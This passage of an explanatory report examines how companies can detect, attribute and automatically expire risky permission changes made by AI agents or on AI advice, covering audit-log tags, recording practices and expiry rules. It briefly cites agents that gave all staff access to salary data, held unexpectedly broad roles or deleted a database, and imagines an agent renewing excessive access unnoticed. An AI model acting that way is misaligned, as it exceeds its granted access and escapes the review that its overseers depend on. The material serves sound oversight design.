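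The best reason to expect shorter delays is that agents can leave a fuller record than people do. A session transcript may contain the error message, the command that changed the permission and the agent's stated reason for running it. With the transcript, an analyst doesn't need to rely on Alice's memory. But the stated reason can mislead the analyst just as Alice's honest answer could. For example, "Granted read access so that the report can run" is true but leaves out the important fact of who can now read the salaries.

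Software can also read these records at a scale that people can't. Anthropic had a model read and sort the transcripts of its 400,000 sessions, then compared the results with automatic records of what had happened. Of the sessions that the model labelled as creating or modifying code, more than 90% showed code changes. Identifying the kind of work in a session is much easier than recognising that a permission is wrong, so this is evidence only that reading every transcript is feasible.

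To catch the payroll mistake, the model would also need data on the folder's contents and the group's members. It could then flag the change within minutes, while a person without an alert might never look. The half of surveyed organisations that can't audit every agent action would first have to collect records of those actions. Until they do, a silent change that an agent makes in an unwatched session will probably take longer to detect than the same change made by an administrator who knows about it.

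## Can logs and tags show that an AI was behind a change, and does that help?

Logs can now identify many changes made by AI agents, if the agent works through an account or server that the platform recognises. They can't identify changes that a person makes on an AI's advice, because the platform receives only the person's request. Where logs or tags do mark a change's origin, they help a company investigate agents' changes and set stricter rules for agents, but they are a poor guide to which changes are dangerous.

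### How AWS marks a request from an agent

Agents often access external systems through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI systems to tools. A company can run its own server or use one that AWS runs. AWS (2026) announced the general release of its main managed server on 6 May 2026 and said that agents can use it to call any AWS API.

A managed server adds the mark automatically. AWS describes the sequence:

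1. The agent sends a request to the server, using the credentials of a person or a role.
2. The server checks the credentials, adds two labels called context keys and forwards the request to the service concerned, such as storage. One key is set to "true" for every request from a managed server. The other contains the server's name.
3. The storage service checks the request against the company's access rules, which can refer to the keys. A rule might let both people and agents read files but let only people delete them.
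4. CloudTrail records the request, along with the server's name.

A rule that blocks agents does not affect Alice's own requests, even if the agent uses her credentials, because her requests do not carry the keys. According to AWS, callers cannot forge the keys, because AWS adds them inside its own service.

AWS gives a sample log entry for an agent that read a file using a developer's role. These are its most useful fields:

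| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `userName` | DeveloperRole | The role whose credentials the agent used |
| `invokedBy` | aws-mcp.amazonaws.com | The managed server that forwarded the request |
| `eventName` | GetObject | The operation, here reading a file |
| `eventCategory` | Data | The type of log entry |

Without the server's name, an investigator would probably take this for the developer's own work.

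CloudTrail keeps these entries only if the company has turned on data-event logging. It normally distinguishes management events, such as permission changes, from data events, such as reading a file. But AWS says it classes requests forwarded by its agent servers as data events. Taken literally, this means CloudTrail records Alice's permission change by default but could miss the same change made by her agent. AWS's sample doesn't show whether this happens, because it records a file read, which is a data event anyway. A company can check by making a harmless permission change through the server and looking for the entry.

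The managed server also writes its own log entry for each tool an agent calls. The sample entry in AWS's documentation contains a copy of the request and a session identifier, so an investigator could collect everything an agent did through the server in one session.

A company that runs its own server has to add the mark itself, with session tags:

1. The company changes the server's code so that the server attaches tags, such as "AccessType: AI", whenever it asks AWS for permission to take on a role.
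2. AWS issues temporary credentials for the role, and the tags stay attached until the session ends.
3. The company's access rules can test for the tags, just as they can test for context keys.
4. CloudTrail records the tags in the entry for taking on the role. Later entries contain the session's name, which an investigator can use to find the tags.

The sample code from AWS uses the same session name every time, so an investigator would need other details to tell one session from another. Including a task number in the name would solve this. The company also has to trust its own server's code, because the server chooses the tags.

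Neither method marks requests that bypass such a server, so a missing mark is weak evidence that a person made the change.

### What Microsoft, Google and GitHub record

Microsoft's field for identifying agents in Entra gave the wrong value in the audit log of an early test. Graeber, in *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, examined logs from the May 2026 test for the security company Red Canary, in which an agent added a login secret to another agent's template. The audit log gave the agent's name but labelled its account "notAgentic", the value for ordinary users and applications. Only the sign-in log identified it as an agent.

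The audit entry did not identify a particular sign-in, so Graeber connected the two logs through a third that did, using the time and the account's identifier to find the request there. The two records of the change were 59 seconds apart. A busy agent can make many requests in that time, so this method could easily match the wrong one.

The feature was still a preview, which Graeber suggests may explain the wrong label. Microsoft said in an FAQ from the same month that audit logs did not distinguish agents by default, and advised administrators to look up each account's type separately. By September, Microsoft's documentation said that any value other than "notAgentic" indicates an agent. Microsoft may have fixed the problem by then, but a company should test the field before relying on it. A wrong label is worse than an empty field because it could lead an investigator to rule out an agent.

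Even a correct label has no effect on detection until someone writes a rule that uses it. Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that companies' existing alerts and monitoring rules do not recognise the new values in the sign-in logs.

Google makes the distinction in the account itself. Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM* describes agents as a type of identity separate from people and from the service accounts that ordinary programs use. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information*, customers can't turn off the log of configuration changes on Agent Platform, Google's service for building and running agents. The question that AWS's data events raise therefore doesn't arise there.

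Companies can keep their configuration templates on GitHub, so its records are relevant. GitHub's *Enterprise AI Controls & agent control plane now generally available* (2026) describes one log field that shows whether an agent performed an action and others that identify the user it was acting for. GitHub's *Agentic audit log events* lists another field that identifies the agent's session.

Since March 2026, each commit (a saved set of changes to files) by GitHub's Copilot coding agent has also included a link to the full session log, according to *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (GitHub, 2026). If Copilot had rewritten Alice's template, a reviewer could follow the link and read why the agent gave the whole staff access. None of the AWS, Microsoft or Google records described here links a change so directly to the reason for it.

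But the link is in the template's history, not in the cloud provider's log. If a deployment tool applies the template, the cloud log may show only the tool's account. An investigator who starts from the open folder has to work out which version of the template the tool applied and find the commit behind it.

### Changes that people make on AI advice

When Alice changes a permission herself on an assistant's suggestion, her company can sometimes recover the advice from the assistant's records. GitHub's audit log leaves out the prompts that users send to Copilot from their own machines, according to Cantina's *Who was the agent acting on behalf of*. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) describes a newer feature that fills part of this gap by letting companies collect prompts, responses and tool calls from agent sessions, including those in several code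 editors.

With those records, an investigator could search for a conversation about the payroll folder from shortly before its permissions changed. The search would find nothing if Alice had asked a different chatbot. It could also mislead the investigator, because she might have asked the assistant, rejected its answer and followed a colleague's advice. The company would also be storing its employees' prompts, which may contain confidential data, such as salaries that Alice pasted in with an error message.

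A simpler method is to ask people to say when they used AI advice. For example, the Linux kernel's guide *AI Coding Assistants* asks contributors who used an AI tool to add an "Assisted-by" line to the commit message, naming the tool and the model version. An AI may not add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code, so a person remains responsible for the change.

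A company could add the same line to its change tickets, the forms in which administrators describe a change and request approval. Alice would enter the assistant's name and a link to the conversation. This takes almost no effort and works with any chatbot, but Alice has to remember to do it and be willing to. An urgent fix like hers may also not have a ticket.

How a company uses the label also affects how honestly people apply it. If ticking "AI-assisted" delays approval by a day, Alice has a good reason not to tick it. The unlabeled changes would then probably include the hurried ones the company most needs to know about. Declared labels should work better if they don't affect how quickly a change goes through.

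A company that has chat records could also estimate how often people leave the label out. If the records clearly connect 50 recent changes to an assistant's advice and only 30 of those have a label, about 40% of such changes are unlabeled. The estimate would not cover people who use chatbots the company can't monitor, and they may be less likely to label their changes.

### What to record besides the mark

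A label that says only "AI" doesn't give an investigator much to work with. A minimal record needs about six items, shown here for the payroll folder:

| Item | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Alice | Finding someone who can explain the change |
| Agent and model | The assistant's name and version | Finding other changes with the same origin |
| Advice or session | A link to the conversation or session log | Seeing what the AI knew and what it suggested |
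| Reason | "Salary report can't read the folder" | Checking whether the change fits the need |
| Approver | "None" | Knowing whether a second person looked at it |
| Prior state | "Read access: payroll team, six people" | Seeing what changed, and restoring it |

The reason and the prior state are probably the most useful items for recognising this mistake. One reporting tool needed access, but the change gave access to the whole staff. A reviewer could notice the mismatch without reading the conversation or knowing that an AI was involved.

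Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, tested how much the contents of a record affect an investigation. They built logging software that writes a record whenever information moves into or out of an agent's working text, its session history, its long-term memory or the outside world. They produced 240 runs of multi-step tasks and planted a fault in 120 of them. The faults included losing a user's restriction when the agent summarised its history and reusing an old approval.

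The researchers checked how often each type of record allowed software to trace a failure back to the exact step that caused it:

| Record | Faulty runs traced to the right step |
|---|---|
| Standard log of the agent's activity | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% |
| Full record | 98.3% |
| Full record without the sources of information | 48.3% |
| Full record without approvals and saved-state references | 65.0% |
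| Full record without before-and-after comparisons of rewritten text | 83.3% |

Each entry in the full record averaged 524 bytes, and basic logging typically took less than a tenth of a millisecond. Some checks, such as whether a summary preserved a restriction in different words, need a language model and would take longer.

The 98.3% is probably much higher than a company would achieve in practice, because Shah and Kathrotia designed both the records and the faults. The low result for tool calls is more informative, because an ordinary audit log, like a list of tool calls, contains the command that opened the folder but not the misunderstanding behind it. The experiment also used software for the tracing, so it doesn't show how much time a better record would save a human analyst.

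### Experiments on agents' own settings

Two other 2026 projects, AgentRiskBOM and KYA, record an agent's own configuration and compare it with earlier versions. An agent that gains a new tool or loses an approval step can do more damage, even if nobody has touched the folders it works on.

In *AgentRiskBOM*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) adapted the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program. Their version lists what an agent can do, including its tools, its credentials, the actions that need approval and the logs it keeps. They described 13 open-source agents in this format, then made up to three random changes to each description, such as adding a tool, increasing the agent's autonomy or turning off logging. Their software found all 33 changes and correctly identified the type of each.

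This perfect score came from an easy test. The software compared two structured files, and every planted change altered a field it was designed to compare. If an administrator gives an agent broader credentials and nobody updates the file, the software will miss the change. The agents' low scores on whether an investigator could reconstruct an incident are more useful. On the researchers' own scale of 0 to 100, coding agents averaged 34.6 and agents that answer questions from retrieved documents averaged 21.0.

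*KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes software that uses a hash, a short code calculated from a text, to detect changes in an agent's definition. The software puts 18 fields, including the agent's instructions, tools, model and access level, into a standard format and calculates the hash from them. Changing a single character in any field produces a different hash. When the hash no longer matches that of the approved version, the software lists the fields that changed and prompts a person to review them.

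KYA passed all 36 of its compatibility tests, which covered nine groups of functions, including drift detection, on four database systems. The tests show that the functions run, but Quadri does not report how many drift alerts would concern harmful changes. KYA blocked or flagged 1,068 of 1,200 hostile test prompts (89%), but that rate does not measure drift detection. The hash also stays the same if a model's supplier changes the model's behavior but not its name.

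One KYA feature would make the approver field in a change record more reliable. It records how much human supervision an agent had in each run and compares this with the agent's settings. A company could then discover that an agent configured for partial supervision was running without any 90% of the time.

Neither project tested changes that agents make to other systems. Their software could report that Alice's agent had gained permission to change folder access, but not that it had opened the payroll folder. A report of permissions could still have been useful in the December 2025 disruption at AWS, where Amazon says the engineers had not expected Kiro's role to be so broad. With an accurate record of the role's permissions, the engineers could have checked them before letting Kiro make changes.

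### Legal duties and standards

The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Under Article 12, the system must be able to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the company that supplies the system and the organisation that uses it to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. (KYA's compliance table gives ten years for the Act, but that is the period for technical documentation.)

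An assistant that helps Alice fix folder permissions would not normally count as high-risk, but an agent that acts as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure could. Even then, the logging duty covers the AI system's own log and does not require a mark in the log of the cloud service where the agent makes a change. Keeping logs for six months would also not be long enough for a folder that stays open for a year.

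The duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

In the United States, NIST is working on voluntary guidance. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which proposes a project on applying existing identity standards to agents. The paper's questions include how to log an agent's actions and connect them to the person who authorised them, but it does not require anyone to mark a change.

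### Should companies check changes by origin or by effect?

Marks are most useful once someone has found one bad change. Suppose an analyst learns that an agent gave a group called "Reporting" access to the payroll folder because it assumed that the group contained only the reporting team. The agent may have made the same assumption about other folders. If the log identifies the agent and its sessions, the analyst can list its other permission changes and check them the same day. Any mistakes among them might otherwise have gone unnoticed for months. If the agent worked under Alice's name with no mark, its changes would be mixed in with years of her own.

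A mark can also help an analyst investigate a single alert faster, because the analyst can open the session log without waiting for Alice to reply. But this saves little time if the alert has already waited two days in a queue. In the invented slow organisation with a 65-hour detection latency, judging the alert took only four hours, so instant judgement would still leave 61 hours. A mark also can't speed up log delivery, because it arrives with the log entry. Many companies would first have to collect the records, since only 49% of respondents in the survey Zorz reported said they could audit every agent action.

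Different rules for agents can do more, because they can prevent the change. With context keys, a company could let Alice change the payroll folder's permissions but refuse the same request from her agent, leaving no exposure to detect. But the agent may tell Alice what it was trying to do, and she may then make the change herself. A human would have checked the change, but nothing would automatically mark the AI's involvement. In that case, the rule helps only if Alice checks the change more carefully than she would have checked an approval prompt.

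For finding unsafe changes in the first place, a change's effect is usually a better guide than its origin. A folder open to all staff is equally exposed whether an agent, Alice or a colleague opened it. An invented example shows how much this can matter. A company makes 1,000 configuration changes a day:

- AI is behind 300 of them, and 2% of these are unsafe, which makes 6 unsafe changes.
- People make the other 700 without AI, and 1% of these are unsafe, which makes 7.

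The company therefore has 13 unsafe changes a day to find. Suppose also that 50 of the 1,000 changes give somebody new access, and that 10 of the 13 unsafe changes are among those 50. If a reviewer always recognises an unsafe change, the options compare as follows:

| Changes to check | Number checked | Unsafe changes found | Checks per unsafe change found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random selection | 300 | About 4 | 77 |
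| All changes with an AI mark | 300 | 6 | 50 |
| All changes that widen access | 50 | 10 | 5 |

In this example, AI-originated changes are twice as likely to be unsafe, so checking the changes marked as AI-originated finds more unsafe ones than checking the same number at random. But it still misses more than half of the unsafe changes, including all seven that people made without AI. Checking the changes that widen access finds four more unsafe changes than checking the marked ones, with a sixth of the work.

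The figure of 10 out of 13 is an assumption, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it being that high. A reviewer who checks 50 marked changes finds one unsafe change on average. Checking the 50 changes that widen access is a better use of the same time if at least two of them are unsafe. The mark would be as good a guide as widened access only if 20% of AI-originated changes were unsafe, which is ten times the assumed rate.

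The example also assumes that every AI-originated change is marked. If a third are not, perhaps because people left the label out of their tickets, checking the 200 marked changes finds only four unsafe ones. A check based on effect doesn't need anyone to declare that AI was involved, because it compares the permissions before and after the change.

A check for changes that widen access can miss some unsafe changes. Adding someone to a group can give them access to the payroll folder without changing the folder's permissions, so the check has to cover group membership too. The three unsafe changes it misses in the example might involve switching off a log or keeping backups for less time, neither of which gives anyone new access. The company should expand its list to include changes that remove a protection before it spends time on the 250 or more marked changes that do not widen access.

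## Should changes made on AI advice expire automatically?

Automatic expiry undoes a change at a set time unless someone renews it. It suits changes that grant new access or switch off a protection, because it limits how long a mistake can last even if nobody notices it. It works badly for many other changes, and it cannot restore deleted data or undo the exposure of private information such as salaries. Whether a change was made on AI advice should have little influence on whether it expires, but should affect who may renew it.

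### Expiring access and expiring changes

Many companies already give agents access that expires, but the changes an agent makes can outlast its access. Suppose Alice's agent receives administrator rights for one hour and opens the payroll folder to all staff after ten minutes. When its rights end 50 minutes later, the folder stays open, because the new permission is part of the folder's settings and does not depend on the agent's login.

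Encore, which sells a deployment platform, describes the usual arrangement in *Just-in-time Access*: the platform gets temporary rights when a deployment starts, uses them to apply the change and then loses them. This limits what a thief could do with a stolen login, but the change remains, as intended. AWS customers can also give an outside supplier temporary access. AWS's *CloudTrail* (2025) explains how to trace what the supplier did, but a customer who finds a bad change still has to undo it.

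Cutting off a login early doesn't help either. *Network Configuration Protocol (NETCONF)* (Enns, 2011), a standard way for programs to configure routers and other network devices, lets an administrator forcibly end another user's session, but in most cases this does not undo the changes already made in it.

To make the change itself expire, a company needs a record of the earlier settings, a timer, and an account that can still restore those settings when the time is up. The agent's own account may have lost access by then.

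Little research on AI agents covers rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run and retain memory over long periods, found that only 27 of 435 works had any rollback mechanism. That count includes systems that only correct an agent's own memory, so mechanisms for undoing an agent's effects on other systems are rarer still. Expiry is better established in older kinds of software.

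### Changes that need confirmation within minutes

The NETCONF standard includes an optional feature called a confirmed commit. The name is misleading, since the change still needs confirming:

1. The operator prepares the new settings in a draft, called the candidate configuration.
2. The operator puts the draft into force with a command that also starts a timer, set to 600 seconds by default.
3. If the operator sends a second command before the time is up, the change becomes permanent.
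4. If not, the device restores its earlier configuration.

The operator can extend the timer or cancel the change immediately. By default, the device also restores the old configuration if the operator's session ends or the device restarts during the wait. The RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2013) clarifies that if the operator makes several unconfirmed changes in a row, the device goes back to the state before the first.

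Automatic rollback is most useful when a change locks out the person who made it. Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* explains that on Juniper's network devices, the rollback restores access after the confirmation deadline.

Automatic expiry could have helped Cloudflare in June 2022. *Cloudflare outage on June 21, 2022* (Strickx and Hartman, 2022) reports that a change to network settings took 19 of the company's busiest data centres offline at 06:27 UTC. Engineers declared an incident within five minutes but had trouble reaching the affected locations because the change had cut off their normal access. They found the cause at 06:58, but the fault kept coming back because some of them accidentally undid their colleagues' repairs. They finished reversing the change at 07:42.

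Cloudflare said that automatic rollback of unconfirmed changes would have greatly shortened the repair. If nobody had confirmed the change within the standard ten minutes, the devices would have returned to their previous configuration at about 06:37. Rollback would have done little to speed up detection, since Cloudflare noticed the problem almost at once.

A ten-minute timer would help very little with the payroll folder. Alice would see that the report runs and confirm the change, and so would an agent that ran the same test. The standard allows a different session to send the confirmation, so a company could ask a second person to do it, but that person would need to check who can read the folder as well as whether the report works.

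Some research systems apply a similar idea to agents. *POLAR* (2026) describes STRATUS, in which agents repair faults in small groups of actions. An "undo agent" records the actions and can reverse them, and a numerical severity score determines whether each group is kept. This score could help detect a repair that makes an outage worse, but it probably wouldn't change if a repair granted an overly broad permission.

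### Time-limited permissions and leases

Cloud providers offer permissions with an end date, mainly for administrators. Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview* describes how a company specifies who may request extra rights, which roles they can receive and the maximum duration. The company can also require a reason or a second person's approval. The service removes the roles when the grant ends, according to Google Cloud's *Request temporary elevated access with Privileged Access Manager*. The consultancy Theodo describes Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management as an earlier and very similar service for Azure.

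When the change is a permission, these services do make it expire. They don't need a copy of the old settings, because they only have to remove the added permission. If a seven-day grant had been Alice's only way to open the payroll folder, the access would have ended automatically the following week. But if she also has a standing right to edit the folder's permissions, she can bypass the service and grant access directly, with no end date unless she adds one.

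Large numbers of temporary grants can cause technical problems too. Google Cloud warns that each active grant takes up space in a resource's access policy, which has a maximum size. Once the policy is full, new requests fail.

Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, studied how long a grant should last on file servers. When a workstation fetches a file, the server also gives it a lease of, for example, ten seconds. During that time nobody can change the file without the workstation's approval, so the workstation can safely reuse its copy. If the workstation crashes and can't approve a change, the server only has to wait for the lease to run out.

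Short leases reduce that wait, while long ones reduce the number of renewals. If a workstation reads a file R times a second and its lease lasts t seconds, each request for a lease covers 1 + Rt reads on average. For a file that only one workstation uses:

renewal traffic compared with checking every read = 1 / (1 + Rt)

Gray and Cheriton measured 0.864 reads a second, so a ten-second lease cut this traffic to about a tenth. The server's total traffic was then only 4.5% higher than with leases that never expired. Most of the benefit came from the first few seconds, so they saw little reason to accept the drawbacks of longer leases.

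Permissions are harder to expire automatically because people often have to renew them. If a company has 1,000 grants that are all still needed and each lasts seven days, somebody has to renew 143 a day. At two minutes each, that takes almost five hours a day. A 90-day term would reduce this to 11 renewals and 22 minutes a day.

A workstation renews a lease only if it uses the file again. A company could copy this by automatically renewing only the permissions still in use. The payroll grant would still be renewed, because the reporting tool uses it. The rule would work better if it applied to each member of the group separately. Most of the staff would then lose access and the tool would keep it, but so would any employee who had been reading colleagues' salaries.

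### Why web certificates are getting shorter lives

Web certificates are the clearest case of an industry choosing expiry over detection. Browsers use them to check that a site belongs to the domain in its address. A certificate can become unsafe before it expires, for example if someone steals the site's private key. The issuer is then supposed to revoke it, and browsers have to find out about the revocation.

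The CA/Browser Forum, a group of certificate issuers and makers of browsers and other software, calls relying on revocation alone "untenable" in *Ballot SC081v3* (2025). It says that the services that publish revocations can be slow or overloaded, and that issuers do not always revoke a bad certificate on time, even when the rules require it within 24 hours. An expiry date is much more dependable because the browser reads it from the certificate and refuses the certificate after that date, without anyone having to notice a problem first.

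The forum therefore voted to reduce the maximum certificate lifetime from 398 days to 47. Twenty-five issuers voted in favour and five abstained, and Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted yes. The first cut, to 200 days, took effect on 15 March 2026, according to DigiCert's *Shortened TLS/SSL Certificate Validity*. The 47-day limit begins on 15 March 2029.

TWCA, one of the abstaining issuers, agreed that shorter lifetimes reduce risk but thought the last step, from 100 days to 47, was too drastic. In a statement that the security researcher Helme reproduces, it warned that sites that fail to automate their renewals might give up encrypted connections, in which case expiry would have made them less safe.

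The non-profit certificate issuer Let's Encrypt tried to avoid this problem when it launched in 2015. *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* explains that Let's Encrypt chose a 90-day certificate lifetime because it was short enough to encourage automation but long enough for people to renew by hand. Let's Encrypt now plans to shorten this to 45 days by February 2028, since automatic renewal has become common. *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* adds that shorter lifetimes make revocation more efficient, so expiry can help detection as well as replace it.

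The comparison with certificates only partly supports making permissions expire. Noticing a wrong permission is no more reliable than revoking a certificate, which is an argument for expiry. But a computer can check who controls a domain each time it renews a certificate, while deciding whether a group should be able to read salaries usually takes a person's judgement. Frequent renewals would therefore take far more work for permissions.

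### How much exposure expiry prevents

The benefit of automatic expiry depends on how long a mistake would otherwise go unnoticed. Let D be the mean detection latency and L the time until a change expires. Assume that an unnoticed mistake is equally likely to be noticed on any day, however long it has lasted. Latencies then follow an exponential distribution, and the share of mistakes still unnoticed after time t is e^(−t/D).

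With expiry, each mistake lasts until somebody notices it or until L, whichever comes first. Adding up the share still unnoticed at each moment from 0 to L gives the mean:

mean exposure window = D × (1 − e^(−L/D))

The formula ignores repair time and assumes that nobody renews a bad change.

| Mean detection latency (D) | Expiry after 1 day | After 7 days | After 30 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
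| 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 30 days | 1.0 day | 6.2 days | 19.0 days | 28.5 days |
| 365 days | 1.0 day | 6.9 days | 28.8 days | 79.8 days |

If a company takes 30 days on average to notice a bad permission, a seven-day expiry removes 79% of the exposure. If it takes two hours, the same rule removes almost none, because someone has nearly always dealt with the mistake well before the week ends. A company that monitors a folder well therefore gains little from expiry there, and could put the effort into resources it monitors badly.

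Real latencies probably vary more than the exponential distribution allows, which makes expiry more valuable. In the earlier example of 100 permission mistakes, the mean was 5.45 days. A seven-day expiry would leave the 90 one-day mistakes alone and cut the other ten to a week each:

(90 × 1 + 10 × 7) / 100 = 1.6 days

That is a reduction of 71%, compared with 28% if the latencies had the same mean but followed an exponential distribution. Most of the 71% reduction comes from the single mistake that would have lasted a year.

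Expiry can also hide mistakes. With D at 30 days and L at seven, 79% of bad changes would lapse before anyone recognised them. The company would never ask who had read the salaries in the meantime, and Alice or her agent might open the folder again the next month. A list of lapsed permissions and who used each one would give the company a chance to find out.

### Outages and careless renewals

Some changes that expire are still needed. In December 2020, Gmail, YouTube and many other Google services failed for 47 minutes after a temporary exemption expired. SecurityWeek's *Google Issues Post Mortem on Gmail, YouTube Outage* quotes the company's explanation. In October, Google had begun moving its login service to a new system for allocating resources, but parts of the old system left in place wrongly reported that the service was using none. The exemption kept this error from affecting the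 service at first. When it expired, automatic tools cut the service's allocation, and Google could no longer verify its users' logins.

Google said the failure "was immediately clear", but its cause was already two months old. Google's safety checks against unintended cuts didn't cover a service that reported no use.

An expiring permission can fail in the same way. If the payroll grant lapses, the report stops working and somebody complains. This is a drawback, but expiry also corrects the drift towards too much access, because somebody has to ask to keep the access that is needed, and the rest lapses without complaint. Companies can reduce the disruption by warning the owner in advance and setting expiry for a weekday morning, when someone can restore access quickly.

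The quickest way to stop the complaint is to renew everything, which creates another risk. Microsoft's AI researchers once published a link on GitHub to share training data, but the link mistakenly gave full control over an entire storage account. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the account also held 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers. The link appeared in July 2020 and was due to expire on 5 October 2021, but the day after that date, someone extended it to 2051.

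The extension left the excessive access in place. The cloud security company Wiz found the link in June 2023, and Microsoft disabled it two days later. If the original expiry date had stood, the exposure would have ended after less than 15 months instead of almost three years. Microsoft had another type of link that could last at most seven days. Such a limit requires people to renew access regularly, but it doesn't ensure that they check what they are renewing.

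Figures on regular access reviews, in which managers go through lists of existing permissions and decide which to keep, suggest that many reviewers leave excessive permissions in place. *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) cites a case study of an organisation whose reviewers revoked only 1.2% of permissions. Ten specialists interviewed for the paper estimated that 22.8% of permissions in medium and large organisations are excessive. Two of the paper's four authors work for Nexis, which sells software for such reviews.

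If both figures applied to the same company, and reviewers revoked only excessive permissions, they would catch about one in 19 and renew the other 95%. The effect on expiry is large. Let r be the chance that somebody renews a bad change when it is about to lapse:

mean exposure window = D × (1 − e^(−L/D)) / (1 − r × e^(−L/D))

With D at 30 days, L at seven days and r at 95%, the mean is about 25 days instead of 6.2, so most of the benefit is lost. This is only an illustration, because the two figures come from different places and the specialists were guessing, but it shows that the quality of renewals can matter more than the length of the term.

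Baumer and colleagues also ran an experiment with 102 participants, mostly students of business informatics and IT security. Each reviewed 160 permissions in a fictitious marketing department, half of them excessive. One group saw "accept" already selected for every permission, another saw "reject", and a third had to choose without a default.

| Default | Permissions kept | Excessive share of those not revoked | Mean time |
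|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 21.0% | 26 minutes |
| Accept | 58.7% | 20.8% | 19 minutes |
| Reject | 51.8% | 22.9% | 21 minutes |

Expiry resembles the "reject" default because a permission ends unless someone acts to keep it. The "reject" group revoked more permissions, but people needed some of the extra ones it revoked, and the permissions it kept were no safer. One participant in the "accept" group kept everything and one in the "reject" group removed everything, both apparently without reading.

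Overall, participants removed roughly three-quarters of the excessive permissions, far more than the real reviewers seem to have managed. They had a one-page description of what each team did, which probably helped a great deal, and they could not disrupt a real colleague's work. A renewal request for the payroll folder should therefore list what it contains, how many people can read it and which of them have used it, because asking only "Renew access for the salary report?" would encourage approval.

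### Later changes and unsafe starting points

Other people may change the same settings before a change expires. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested this in *Can You Undo It?* with text files that an agent had edited. When someone had since changed a different paragraph, restoring the saved copy of the file erased that person's work. Merging the versions kept the work but left conflicts unresolved where the two edits overlapped. In a similar test with a database, removing a table that the agent had created also removed a row someone had added later, even though the database then matched its starting state.

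Network devices have the same weakness. Enns warns that undoing an unconfirmed change can also remove changes made in other sessions, and strongly suggests locking the configuration first. The software company YumaWorks likewise notes that edits made in the meantime are lost. Locking a configuration for ten minutes is practical, but a company can't block all edits to a folder's permissions for a week.

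Expiry should remove only the all-staff entry from the payroll folder's permissions. If a colleague gives a new payroll clerk access on Thursday and Alice's change expires the following Tuesday, restoring the whole saved list of readers would lock out the clerk. Removing only the all-staff entry avoids this, but it could still break anything that depends on that entry, such as a second report that reads the same folder.

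Expiry restores the earlier settings, which may have been the dangerous ones. If an agent closes a network port during an attack and that change expires, the port opens again. If it replaces a leaked password, expiry could bring the leaked one back. An expiry rule should therefore cover only changes that loosen security. When a change both loosens and tightens security, such as replacing one overly broad group with another, reverting it is no safer, so the rule should remove both groups or leave the decision to a person.

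### Harm that a timer cannot reverse

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Somebody must have recorded that state in full, whoever undoes the change must be authorized to do so, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the result. An expiring permission can meet the first two conditions and still fail the third, because a week is more than enough time for someone to copy every salary in the folder.

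They also classified 536 tools that agents can call by how far their effects can be undone. Of the 203 tools that change something, they put 115 (57%) in the least reversible class, which includes sending content to outsiders. These ratings are drafts. When Sufi re-rated 148 tools with an AI's help, 75 ratings matched the drafts, 67 tools were rated less reversible and six were rated more reversible. The 57% also doesn't account for how often agents use each tool, so it doesn't show what share of their actions are irreversible.

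Actions that can't be undone have to be checked before they take effect. *Cordon* (Chen, 2026) proposes software that treats an agent's whole task as one transaction. Changes that can be undone happen in a separate copy, and actions that affect the outside world wait in an outbox until the system has checked them. The nine-second deletion of PocketOS's database would have been a candidate for this treatment, since a seven-day expiry timer could not have restored the data.

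### Which changes should expire

The type of mistake a change could cause, and the safety of the state it would return to, point to different rules:

| Change | Suitable rule | Why |
|---|---|---|
| New access, an opened port, a disabled check | Expiry after some days | Mistakes are often silent, and the old setting is usually safer |
| Network routes, or login and firewall settings that could lock people out | Confirmation within minutes | Mistakes appear quickly but may block their own repair |
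| Removed access, a closed port, a restored check | No expiry | Undoing the change would bring back the danger |
| Deletions, payments, messages to outsiders | Approval beforehand | The effects may be permanent |

Some changes need more than one rule. Opening a folder of medical records to a new group should require approval beforehand because people can read the records immediately, and the access should expire afterwards because the approver may be wrong. Closing a port might need confirmation within minutes in case it cuts off a service, but the closure should not expire later.

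These rules apply whether or not an AI was involved. Nobody has measured whether agents' mistakes take longer to notice than people's, but a company doesn't need to know this to use expiry. Suppose people's mistakes go unnoticed for 30 days on average and agents' for 60. With a seven-day expiry and no careless renewals, the mean exposure would be 6.2 days for people's mistakes and 6.6 days for agents', so a separate rule for AI would add little.

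A rule that covered only AI-originated changes would also be easy to avoid. Session tags identify some agents, but a change that Alice makes on a chatbot's advice would expire only if she declared the advice. She has little reason to declare it if doing so means her fix stops working in a week.

There is a practical case for applying automatic expiry to AI agents first. A company can configure an agent to save the previous settings and put an end date on every permission it grants, which takes the agent almost no time, whereas an administrator in the middle of an urgent repair may forget to do either. If the expiry dates cause few problems, the company can extend the rule to everyone.

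The origin of a permission matters more when it comes up for renewal. An agent responsible for keeping the salary report running would have good reason to renew all-staff access to the payroll data, since the report would fail if that access expired, and could do so every week unnoticed. The agent that made a change should therefore not be able to renew it. Someone responsible for the payroll data should decide, with the option to renew access for the reporting tool alone.

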